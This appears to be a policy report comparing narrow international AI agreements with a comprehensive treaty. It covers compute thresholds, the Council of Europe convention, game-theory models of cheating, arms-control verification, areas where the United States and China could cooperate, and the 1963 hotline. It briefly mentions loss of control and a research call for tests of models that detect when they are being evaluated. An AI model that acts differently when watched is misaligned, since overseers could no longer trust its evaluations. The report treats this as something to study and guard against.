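# Narrow International Agreements on AI Risk: Small-Group Deals and Shared Infrastructure as Alternatives to a Comprehensive Treaty

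## Narrow agreements and comprehensive treaties on AI

A narrow international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) covers only one risk, activity or facility. Two governments might open an incident channel, a standing line for warning each other of serious events involving AI systems. Several governments might jointly test an AI model or share the cost of a supercomputer. The usual alternative in policy debate is a comprehensive treaty, a binding agreement open to most states that sets general rules for developing or using AI. No such treaty was in force in late 2026.

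### Risks and basic terms

Most of these efforts respond to one of three dangers. Loss of control means people can no longer direct or stop a system they have built. Some experts believe this could end in the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", a phrase *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes from a scientific report with contributors from 33 countries. Misuse means someone uses a working system to cause harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or making biological weapons. Military escalation means AI makes a crisis between armed states harder to contain, for example by weakening nuclear deterrence.

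Concern centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Developers and governments run structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what a model can do or how it behaves. Government bodies that test advanced models are known as AI safety institutes, although several, including the British and American ones, now have other names. Those two jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, as Scholefield and colleagues note.

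### Legal forms

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024), a study of treaty design, starts from the definition in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the document's title. States have called their treaties conventions, charters, pacts and covenants.

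A memorandum of understanding records how ministries or agencies intend to work together. It is usually not a treaty, and the signatories generally word it to avoid creating legal obligations. A political commitment is a public promise by governments or companies that has no legal force, so breaking it damages their reputation at most. Such promises often appear in a joint statement, the text that leaders or delegations release after a meeting, though some joint statements record only that a subject came up. A jointly owned body is an organisation that several states found, fund and govern together. A well-known example is CERN, the European physics laboratory, which was established by a treaty.

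Non-binding agreements have become more common because treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, and because American policy in particular has shifted away from them, as Maas and Villalobos noted in *International AI Institutions* (2023).

### Parties, breadth and bindingness

An agreement with few parties can still be broad or binding, because size, scope and legal force are separate properties that can be combined in almost any way.

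The number of parties to an agreement ranges from two (a bilateral agreement) to nearly every state. A small-group or minilateral arrangement includes only the few states whose participation matters most for the problem, from two to a few dozen. Lawyers also call treaties with closed membership plurilateral. An agreement's breadth is the share of the subject it covers, and its bindingness is whether it creates duties in international law.

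The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct of 2023 comes from a small group of rich democracies but is broad in scope, giving general guidance to organisations that develop advanced AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is narrow, since it concerns one kind of weapon, but it is legally binding and almost every state has joined. The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is broad and non-binding, and all 193 of the agency's members at the time adopted it in 2021.

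Whether an agreement is binding is also a poor guide to its depth, meaning how much it changes what its parties would otherwise do. A treaty can oblige states to do what they already do, while a voluntary test programme can change a company's release plans. An agreement's effect depends heavily on verification, which is how parties check that others are keeping their promises. Because no court can compel major powers to comply, an agreement between them also needs to be self-enforcing, so that each party prefers to keep it given how the others would respond to a breach.

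### A treaty that could halt development

Most drafts of a comprehensive treaty begin with compute. Developers count training compute in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and few firms make up the supply chain for the chips that perform them. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more damage. Drafters therefore choose a number of operations and regulate any model whose training exceeds it.

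Proposed compute thresholds vary widely. In their review of proposals since 2023, Scholefield and colleagues found that a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set the threshold at 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI preferred 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. (The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk".) Any threshold also becomes outdated as better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties meet at least once a year to review theirs. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a threshold may need revising every couple of months, which is too often for ordinary treaty amendments.

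Some draft treaties would ban AI development outright above a certain threshold, or reserve it for a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues instead propose a *conditional* AI safety treaty, which would allow development above the threshold as long as inspectors find the risk acceptable.

AI safety institutes would set the threshold and revise it. A developer whose model crosses it would have to let an institute or another public body evaluate the model, with deeper access than ordinary users have, including to its internal workings. These evaluations would take place at intervals during development as well as before release. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's information security, risk management procedures and safety culture. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. Cloud companies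 would report how much compute their customers use. Governments would check on one another by tracing chip sales through customs and financial records, looking for data centres remotely, and inspecting sites, either routinely or when they suspect a breach. Ideally the treaty would cover both military and civilian models, and its proposers say it can work only if both the United States and China join.

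The weakest point in this design is the evidence on which a pause would depend. Britain's institute has warned that evaluations cannot at present certify a system as safe, so inspectors would often have to decide from inconclusive results whether to order a halt. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible verification method and tracking devices inside chips as the least, but customs records show only where chips went, not what anyone trained on them. The design also faces an institutional gap, because China had no official national AI safety institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, though other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

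The proposers concede that governments may not accept such a treaty until the public sees AI risk differently, and that people may respond only to concrete harm. So they want companies to report incidents now. They also want security audits and reporting duties for cloud providers, and all of these measures can start before a treaty.

### The Council of Europe convention

The AI treaty that governments have signed is far milder. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024. The convention covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). States that join must assess the actual and potential effects of AI systems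 on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and reduce the harm. The convention also provides for bans or moratoria on certain applications, as Mobile World Live reported in *Nations sign first legally binding AI treaty*.

The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* has large exemptions. Villalobos and Maas list private actors, national security, national defence and activities before deployment. Private actors are not entirely exempt, because each party must address the risks of private AI, but it may choose how. The declarations in the Dutch government's treaty database show how much these choices can differ. Norway applies the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU does so through its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures".

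The remaining gaps matter more for the dangers described above. A rule that excludes national defence does little about military escalation, and one that excludes work before deployment does not cover a dangerous model still in the laboratory. The convention is broad and binding but not deep if Villalobos and Maas are right that it also pays less attention to advanced models and that its obligations mostly repeat established international rules.

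The convention also does not bind anyone yet. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories after Albania signed in June 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China. A state becomes a party only by ratifying the convention, which means formally consenting to its obligations. The convention enters into force three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The EU, which is not a member, ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina, which is a member, ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). With two of the five required ratifications on record, the convention cannot take effect before 2027, more than two years after it opened for signature.

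The United Nations has universal membership but has not attempted binding rules on AI. Its General Assembly has adopted terms of reference for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, 2025). The panel is meant to assess evidence and the Dialogue to give governments a place to talk, but neither can impose obligations on states.

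### One convention or many institutions

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick (2024) expect this patchwork to persist rather than develop into a single regime. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, they argue that no single body could govern AI, because the problems are too varied and the great powers too divided. They foresee a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, through a UN framework convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the G20 and a network of cities.

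Klein and Patrick see three advantages in the arrangement. Governments can work on scientific assessment, access to the technology and military use in separate forums at the same time. They can choose members to suit the issue, so that a few capable states move quickly on one problem while the UN takes up another. They can also start with declarations and shared norms where a treaty isn't achievable. But with nobody in charge, institutions duplicate each other's work or leave gaps, and it becomes harder to hold any government to account. A state that dislikes one forum can move to another or set up a rival. As modest remedies, Klein and Patrick suggest negotiating common principles early and including rival states on some issues, as Britain did when it invited China to its AI Safety Summit in 2023.

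Villalobos and Maas take the danger of rival forums more seriously. They imagine the United States and its allies concluding a treaty on model safety designed to preserve their lead, while China brings the excluded countries of the Global South into a different one, with strict limits on risk and generous sharing of benefits. International law on AI would then split in two. The World Internet Conference report, whose writing group came from Chinese institutions, also warns of fragmentation. It calls for a framework centred on the UN, arguing that AI's risks cross borders and that rules made by single countries or regions cannot contain them.

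Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention, a treaty that works in two steps. States first agree on objectives and general duties, and set up a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. They then negotiate protocols, which are further treaties that turn the general duties into specific ones. Both blocs could sign the initial text because it would commit them to little at first. States find detailed treaties very hard to amend, so the detailed rules could wait until governments understood the technology better.

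Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that framework conventions have a mixed record. The UN climate convention took effect in 1994, its Kyoto Protocol eleven years later and the Paris Agreement eleven years after that. Some governments also treat a vague minimum duty as all they need to do. One quick success was the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, which entered into force four months after its parent convention. But that convention dealt only with the ozone layer, so the case is at least as encouraging for narrow agreements as for broad ones. Villalobos and Maas also acknowledge that separate treaties on weapons of mass destruction tend to have more specific and robust means of implementation than framework conventions.

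They therefore recommend a hybrid. From the start, the convention would set precise obligations wherever states already agree and have an institution to verify them. It would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps by set dates, and offer trade or technology benefits to parties that comply.

The case for the hybrid depends heavily on how much states already agree. Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and a growing view among governments and experts that some systems should be off limits. The phrase in the resolutions doesn't commit any state to stop doing anything in particular. If states agree on nothing more specific, the precise half of the hybrid would contain little. If Washington and Beijing do agree on a specific prohibition, they could write it into a separate agreement without waiting for a hundred other governments.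 The convention would add a standing conference that obliges them to come back and negotiate the next item. The value of that conference depends on whether narrow agreements would lead to further ones without it.

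## When states gain from cooperating with rivals

Governments that distrust each other have often worked together on strategic technology, mostly out of self-interest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives four reasons. First, some risks cross borders and no state can manage them alone, which is why the United States and China agreed to act jointly against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Second, a state that leads in a technology may give its rival a safety device because an accident in the rival's territory would hurt both of them. Third, regular contact can make an unintended war less likely, which was the purpose of the unarmed observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty. Fourth, some projects cost more than any one state can or will pay. The United States and Russia share the International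 Space Station, and several rivals are building the ITER fusion reactor together, although it is running nine years late.

These reasons explain why a state might sign an agreement. Whether it then complies depends on what it could gain by breaking the agreement.

### Coordination problems and prisoner's dilemmas

Suppose two governments want to compare their test results on the same AI model. Each gets a benefit of 3 if they use the same test method, but only 1 if they use different methods, because the results are then hard to compare. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. Once a government knows which method the other will use, it has no reason to pick a different one, and secretly switching would only spoil its own comparison, so the agreement needs no inspectors or penalties. The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow solved a problem of this kind, since neither side gained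 from a line that only one of them answered.

Governments can still disagree over which method to adopt, because each would like the world to use its own. Chinese companies and officials, for example, have pushed standards that suit them through the International Telecommunication Union. A World Trade Organization agreement requires members to use international standards in place of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. China can then cite this rule to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies operating there. Bucknall and colleagues regard such cases as exceptions and think the main standards bodies still work well.

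Limiting AI development is harder. Suppose two states promise not to train models above a certain size. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If both break the limit, each gets 1, because they bear the cost and danger of a race and neither gets ahead. If one secretly breaks it while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| | State B complies | State B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
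| State A complies | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| State A breaks the limit | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. State A does better by breaking the limit whether B complies (5 instead of 3) or breaks it too (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so if they meet only once, both break the limit and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both complied. The four payoffs are usually called temptation (T = 5), reward (R = 3), punishment (P = 1) and the "sucker's payoff" (S = 0).

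*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents a view common among supporters of an AI race as a dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, then argues against it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work.) The paper argues that a race makes several catastrophes more likely, including loss of control and preventive war, and that the winner would suffer from them too.

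If they are right, the temptation payoff is lower than the table above shows. If it is 2 instead of 5, a state that expects its rival to comply will want to comply too. It would still race if it expected the rival to race, since 1 is better than 0. Two such governments need confidence in each other more than they need threats. Which game governments are playing therefore depends partly on how dangerous they believe advanced AI to be, and a government that sees little danger will still face the original dilemma.

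### Why cheating must come to light quickly

States deal with each other repeatedly, which can make cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that cheats today may lose the benefits of cooperation tomorrow. How much that loss matters to it depends on its discount factor (δ), the weight it gives to the next round relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff in the next round counts for 90 per cent of the same payoff now. The factor is lower if leaders are impatient or doubt that the relationship will last.

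Suppose the other side discovers cheating after *k* rounds and then stops cooperating for good. A state that always complies gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 5 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, for a total of [5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ]/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The discount factor must be at least 0.5 if cheating is detected after one round, about 0.79 if detection takes three rounds, and about 0.94 if it takes twelve.

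If two governments each have a discount factor of 0.7, permanent cooperation might be worth 10 to each of them. Cheating would then be worth 7.3 if the other side notices after one round and 12.1 if it notices after three. The agreement therefore holds if cheating is noticed after one round but fails if it takes three, even though the promise and the penalty are the same in both cases.

A larger gain from cheating also raises the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation. If secretly breaking the limit yielded 9 instead of 5, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.75 with detection after one round and about 0.91 with detection after three. Some people expect the first state with AGI to gain what Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a decisive strategic advantage, enough power to dominate everyone else. A government that believed this might expect no later round in which a rival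 could punish it, so the threat of punishment would do little to deter it.

The formula assumes that nobody raises a false alarm and that the injured government stops cooperating forever after a breach. In practice, evidence of a breach is often ambiguous, and the injured government may prefer to complain but keep cooperating. Both problems make an agreement more fragile than the formula predicts.

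Violations of an AI agreement are hard to detect quickly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that measurements of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. A promise not to build a model with a certain dangerous ability could therefore go unverified for a long time. A promise about a large physical object, such as a data centre, would be easier to monitor, though observing a building from outside reveals little about the work inside.

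### Small coalitions that hold but achieve little

When more than two states are involved, some may prefer to let others do the work. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental treaties, and a version of his coalition model with ten identical states shows how it arises.

Suppose ten states can each pay 2.5 for safety research that makes AI less risky everywhere. Each contribution gives a benefit of 1 to every state, including the one that paid. No state will contribute alone, because it would pay 2.5 and get back 1. If all ten contribute, each receives 10, for a net gain of 7.5.

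However, full cooperation does not last. A state that leaves the group of ten saves 2.5 and loses only the benefit of its own contribution, which is 1, so it ends up with 9 instead of 7.5. Members of every smaller group down to four also gain by leaving. In a group of four, each member nets 1.5 but could have 3 by leaving.

With three members, each receives 3, gives up 2.5 and nets 0.5. If one left, the other two would each receive 2 and give up 2.5, so they would stop contributing. The state that left would then get nothing, so all three stay. No fourth state wants to join, because an outsider already receives 3 without contributing and would net only 1.5 as a member.

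The stable coalition thus has three members, which gain 0.5 each, while the seven states outside it gain 3 each, so the states that sustain the coalition benefit least from it. Together the ten states gain 22.5, compared with 75 under full cooperation. Even if its members complied fully for decades, such an agreement could leave most of the problem unsolved.

Lowering the cost of contributing would shrink the stable coalition. If the cost fell to 1.5, only two states would be needed to make contributing worthwhile, so the stable coalition would have two members and achieve 20 per cent of the possible gain. With a cost of 4.5, it has five members and achieves half of the possible gain, but the possible gain is much smaller. In this model, coalitions achieve the smallest share of the possible gain when full cooperation would be most valuable.

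The ten states in the model are identical, whereas only a handful of countries develop frontier AI or make the chips for it. If three states accounted for nearly all of a risk, an agreement among those three could remove most of it.

The model also assumes that outsiders enjoy the full benefit. If only members could use what the coalition produced, as with a shared supercomputer, a state outside a group of three would get 0 and would net 1.5 by joining. Each further state would also gain by joining, until all ten were members and each netted 7.5. Members can also penalise outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol did through trade restrictions. But exclusion makes little sense when the aim is to spread safety knowledge as widely as possible, and a great power may respond to a penalty by organising a rival group.

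### What inspectors see

Inspections could speed up detection, but states rarely accept them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. This danger helps explain why governments forgo mutual limits even though they have a lot to gain from them, with world military spending at about $2.7 trillion in 2016. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could remove that fear by allowing inspections.

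In their model one state might secretly build weapons and another watches it. During each period a secret programme succeeds with probability *p*. If it has not succeeded, monitoring catches it with probability *d*. Leaving out the discounting of future periods, the first state keeps its promise when

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *p* × *G* − *c*.

Here *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer for complying, which the state loses if its cheating is discovered. *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if the other side caught and punished it, and *c* is the cost of the programme. With illustrative values of *S* = 10, *G* = 20 and *c* = 1, monitoring must catch at least 12.5 per cent of unsuccessful attempts per period if a secret programme has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, and at least half if the chance is 40 per cent.

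Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that inspections must not leave the inspected state so exposed that the other side would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Suppose monitoring has to catch half of all attempts to cheat, but any inspection that could catch more than 30 per cent would reveal too much. The two states cannot agree, even though both would prefer a deal to an arms race. If inspections revealed nothing beyond the banned activity, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat.

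After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and it continued to do so even though it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It resisted inspections most at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that hid the weapons programmes. That office also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

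The great powers faced the same trade-off between the world wars. They agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but failed to limit armies and air forces. Countries could quickly call up conscripts and convert civilian aircraft to military use, and only inspectors could check compliance. Britain refused inspections. Its military stocks had run so low that the head of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would lose faith in British protection if it found out.

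Better-designed inspections can sometimes verify compliance without exposing other military secrets. When the United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating over intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the Americans proposed inspections at any time and place. The Soviets refused, and the Americans eventually decided they could not accept such inspections either. Later in the decade, the Americans suggested inspecting a single production plant, using a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but could not reveal the design of other missiles. Soviet leaders also concluded that inspections would embarrass their military more than weaken it. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

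Coe and Vaynman calculate that the three arms races they studied, over Iraq, between the world wars and during the Cold War, account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. But their explanation relies on inferring officials' motives from documents, and other causes are hard to rule out. For example, they attribute the success of the American–Soviet arms talks of the early 1970s to better satellites, while Vaynman's later paper with Volpe, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), gives more weight to changes in the missiles. The Soviets had begun to put them in underground silos, so they no longer looked like space rockets on a launch pad.

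Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Wide use matters because inspectors of a common technology will see many unrelated secrets. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses and usually sits apart from other facilities, so many states have accepted inspections of their nuclear plants. Technologies that are both widely used and hard to tell apart in this way fall into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone", which contains cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology and space technology since about 1970. States have reached almost no arms control agreements on these, and the main exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious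 verification problems.

AI models resemble the technologies in the dead zone. The same model can write business software and plan a cyberattack, and companies and armed forces use AI for many kinds of work. This is a strong argument against a general limit on military AI. It is a weaker argument against an agreement on something easier to isolate, such as the number of advanced chips in a large data centre, or an agreement that requires no inspections.

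### Helping a rival avoid accidents

A state can also make a rival safer without asking it to give anything up. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union, since an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, used this case and others to study when such transfers succeed. He compared how the United States cooperated on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, and how it cooperated with China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, highlights two factors from Ding's account, the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides. The early locks were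 simple enough that the Americans could explain the idea behind them without revealing how their weapons worked. More complex safety systems require much more trust, because specialists from both countries have to work closely together and each side risks exposing its secrets.

The Chinese case shows how easily politics can interrupt technical cooperation between rivals. Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories began in the mid-1990s and ended within a few years amid American accusations of Chinese espionage. Contacts later resumed on less sensitive subjects. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes joint work between Stanford University and Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, including work on protection against nuclear terrorism. This work built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries.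 In 2016 the two governments jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing.

Strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. NTI still holds unofficial talks with Chinese experts, most recently at the same centre in July 2026. The talks do not commit either government to anything, but because of them, some specialists in each country will know whom to call if their governments decide to cooperate again.

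*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, treats the nuclear locks as a precedent for AI. It suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest, and that prior contact between experts can be critical to cooperation. But it warns against helping China build more capable AI in the process.

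That warning is harder to follow with AI than it was with locks. A lock made a warhead safer without making it more powerful, but some AI safety methods also make a model more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This can make the model less likely to produce harmful text, and it also makes the model a better product.

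### Which AI safety work can rivals share?

American and Chinese scientists already do a lot of AI research together, though their governments have cooperated far less. Bucknall and colleagues report that no other two countries' researchers collaborate more on AI. They also find that since 2017, China has been the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers writing AI safety papers, although most of these papers have no foreign co-author.

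Bucknall and colleagues examine four areas of technical work to find out where governments could do more. The first is verification, which is research on ways to check claims about AI, such as a developer's claim about how much computing power it used to train a model. The second is protocols, which are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. The third is infrastructure, meaning shared computers and software for safety research. The fourth is evaluations of AI models.

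They then ask whether work in each area could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a weakness in a shared system. The answers below are on a scale from minimal to moderate.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to a rival | Exposure of other secrets | Chance to do harm |
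|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research and protocols are easier for rivals to share than infrastructure and evaluations. They do not rank the areas within each pair. They compare only the risks of cooperation and leave the benefits for later research, so they do not claim to have found the best areas for cooperation.

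Protocols are the best candidates for cooperation because writing them mostly means recording what everyone already knows. Verification research is nearly as suitable because the parties can decide in advance what they will check, much as members of the Open Skies Treaty could fly only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. But a partner could build a secret flaw into a verification tool and use it later to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying outsiders to find the flaws.

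Evaluating models with a rival is risky because testers need methods for getting the best out of a model to measure the most it can do, and the rival could use those methods to improve its own systems. Tests of whether a model can help attack computer networks or make biological weapons also draw on knowledge that governments keep secret. Rivals could more safely compare how often models give false or biased answers, or work together on making tests more reliable. Sharing infrastructure is risky too, because a supercomputer bought for safety research can also be used to train a dangerous model.

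The ratings are informed judgements, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. A similar exercise in Beijing might reach different answers, especially about which information is sensitive. The risk of cooperating also depends on the details within each area. Sharing a definition of an incident is harmless, but sharing a detailed protocol for protecting military systems would not be.

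RAND is more cautious, and suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical subjects with China altogether and discuss risk management procedures or incident reporting instead. That would rule out most joint research on verification, which Bucknall and colleagues put in their easier group. The evidence is strongest for work on protocols, which both sources support. But protocols are also the least demanding of the four, and an agreement that only records common practice may change very little. If rivals ever want to limit something, they will need verification methods that both trust, and these are hard to develop without some joint technical work.

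Scientists have taken a broader view of what countries could share. Singapore convened a meeting on AI safety in May 2026, and more than 100 contributors from 13 countries produced a consensus on research priorities. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab. They say countries often have a mutual interest in research on managing AI's risks, at least where it does not touch sensitive intellectual property. They think countries can agree on where research should go, and share much of what they learn, with little or no loss of competitive advantage.

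The contributors single out the misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as a shared international concern. Once a developer releases such a model, nobody can recall it, and the risks spread across borders. The consensus also calls for common reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI, worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and better tests for models that can detect when they are being evaluated.

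This is good evidence that experts in rival countries worry about similar things, but weaker evidence that their governments could work on them together. The contributors did not commit any government, and they cite Bucknall and colleagues for the claim of mutual interest, so the two sources are not independent. Some of the priorities, such as harder tests of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks, also fall in areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider sensitive. The United States and China might both benefit from such tests and still refuse to show each other how they run them.

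### Conditions to look for in the cases

The models and historical cases suggest six conditions under which a narrow agreement between rivals should work. An agreement that only solves a coordination problem does not need the second, third or fourth.

1. Each party is better off keeping the agreement than leaving it, as long as the others keep it too.
2. The other parties can discover a breach before the cheat has gained much from it.
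3. Checking compliance does not reveal secrets that matter more to the inspected state than the agreement does.
4. The injured party has a response that would hurt the cheat and that it would be willing to use.
5. The states that cause most of the problem are members, or membership brings benefits that outsiders cannot get.
6. Officials or experts on each side know their counterparts and stay in contact when political relations worsen.

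## Cold War crisis channels and the US–China military hotlines

Rival nuclear powers have had narrow agreements on accidents and emergencies for more than sixty years, much longer than any agreement on AI has existed. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a direct line between their leaders in 1963 and agreed on rules for their navies in 1972. The United States and China later built similar links, but Chinese officials have repeatedly left American calls unanswered.

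### The 1963 hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had to communicate through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) reports that Kennedy's advisers at one point held two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess at Moscow's intentions. The Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a messenger to carry its telegrams, and the ambassador later recalled praying that the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (retold in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl, 2024).

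Proposals for a direct line had failed in 1958. Two months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States tried again, and this time the Soviet Union agreed. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), their first bilateral arms control agreement, on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

The main text has three short paragraphs. Each government had to keep the link working on its own territory and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither leader had to reply. The line was for use "in time of emergency". The text does not define this phrase because the Americans saw no need to list the situations in advance.

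An annex specified a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier. Each side sent messages in its own language, so each gave the other four sets of printing equipment for its alphabet. Each also prepared the coding tapes for its own messages. The United States delivered its tapes through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviet Union delivered its tapes through the American embassy in Moscow. The Soviet Union paid the rent for the cable between Moscow and Helsinki, the United States paid for the stretch between Washington and London, and they split the rest. Because the link carried text, leaders had time to read a message carefully before answering, an advantage that *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) notes.

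The best-documented use of the hotline came during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the superpowers backed opposite sides. Their leaders exchanged twenty messages while trying to arrange a ceasefire, and the Americans used the line to explain their fleet's movements in the Mediterranean. But on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action unless Israel stopped fighting within hours. President Lyndon Johnson responded by ordering the fleet closer to Syria. Israel, which had by then captured the Golan Heights, stopped soon afterwards. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at that moment. But Johnson also learned quickly through it how angry Moscow was, and he might have misjudged Soviet intentions more badly without it.

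Later leaders also used the line to apply pressure. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, recalled sending a message "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow during the India–Pakistan war of 1971. Jimmy Carter said he used it for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Leaders also used the hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. But nobody used it in the weeks before the 1967 war, when there was still time to prevent the fighting.

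### Do hotlines prevent wars?

Caspar Weinberger, the American defence secretary, called the link "invaluable in major crises" in 1983, and both governments have maintained and upgraded it, adding satellites in the 1970s, fax in the 1980s and email in 2008. A companion agreement in 1971 listed some events they would report over it, including missile launches that the other side might misunderstand.

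None of this proves that the hotline prevented a war. Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, points out that nobody can rerun history without the hotline and that most crisis messages remain secret. The known cases may therefore be unrepresentative. Two governments that want to avoid war are also more likely both to install a hotline and to settle their crises peacefully, which makes the hotline's own effect hard to isolate. Faster ordinary communications have eroded the line's original advantage, although a message on it still signals that the sender considers the matter urgent.

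A hotline might be most valuable after fighting has started. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies need to communicate to keep a war limited and to end it. An all-out nuclear war would kill many times more people than a limited one, so even a small chance of stopping the escalation would justify a large expense. But a Harvard group warned in 1983 that the hotline might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange", and the Australian scholar Desmond Ball reached a similar conclusion in 1991. Both terminals are in or near capitals that an enemy would probably attack. The original cable was fragile even in peacetime, and a farmer in Finland cut it with his plough in 1965. These assessments are old and the details of the present system are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much sturdier it has become.

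### Rules for navies at sea

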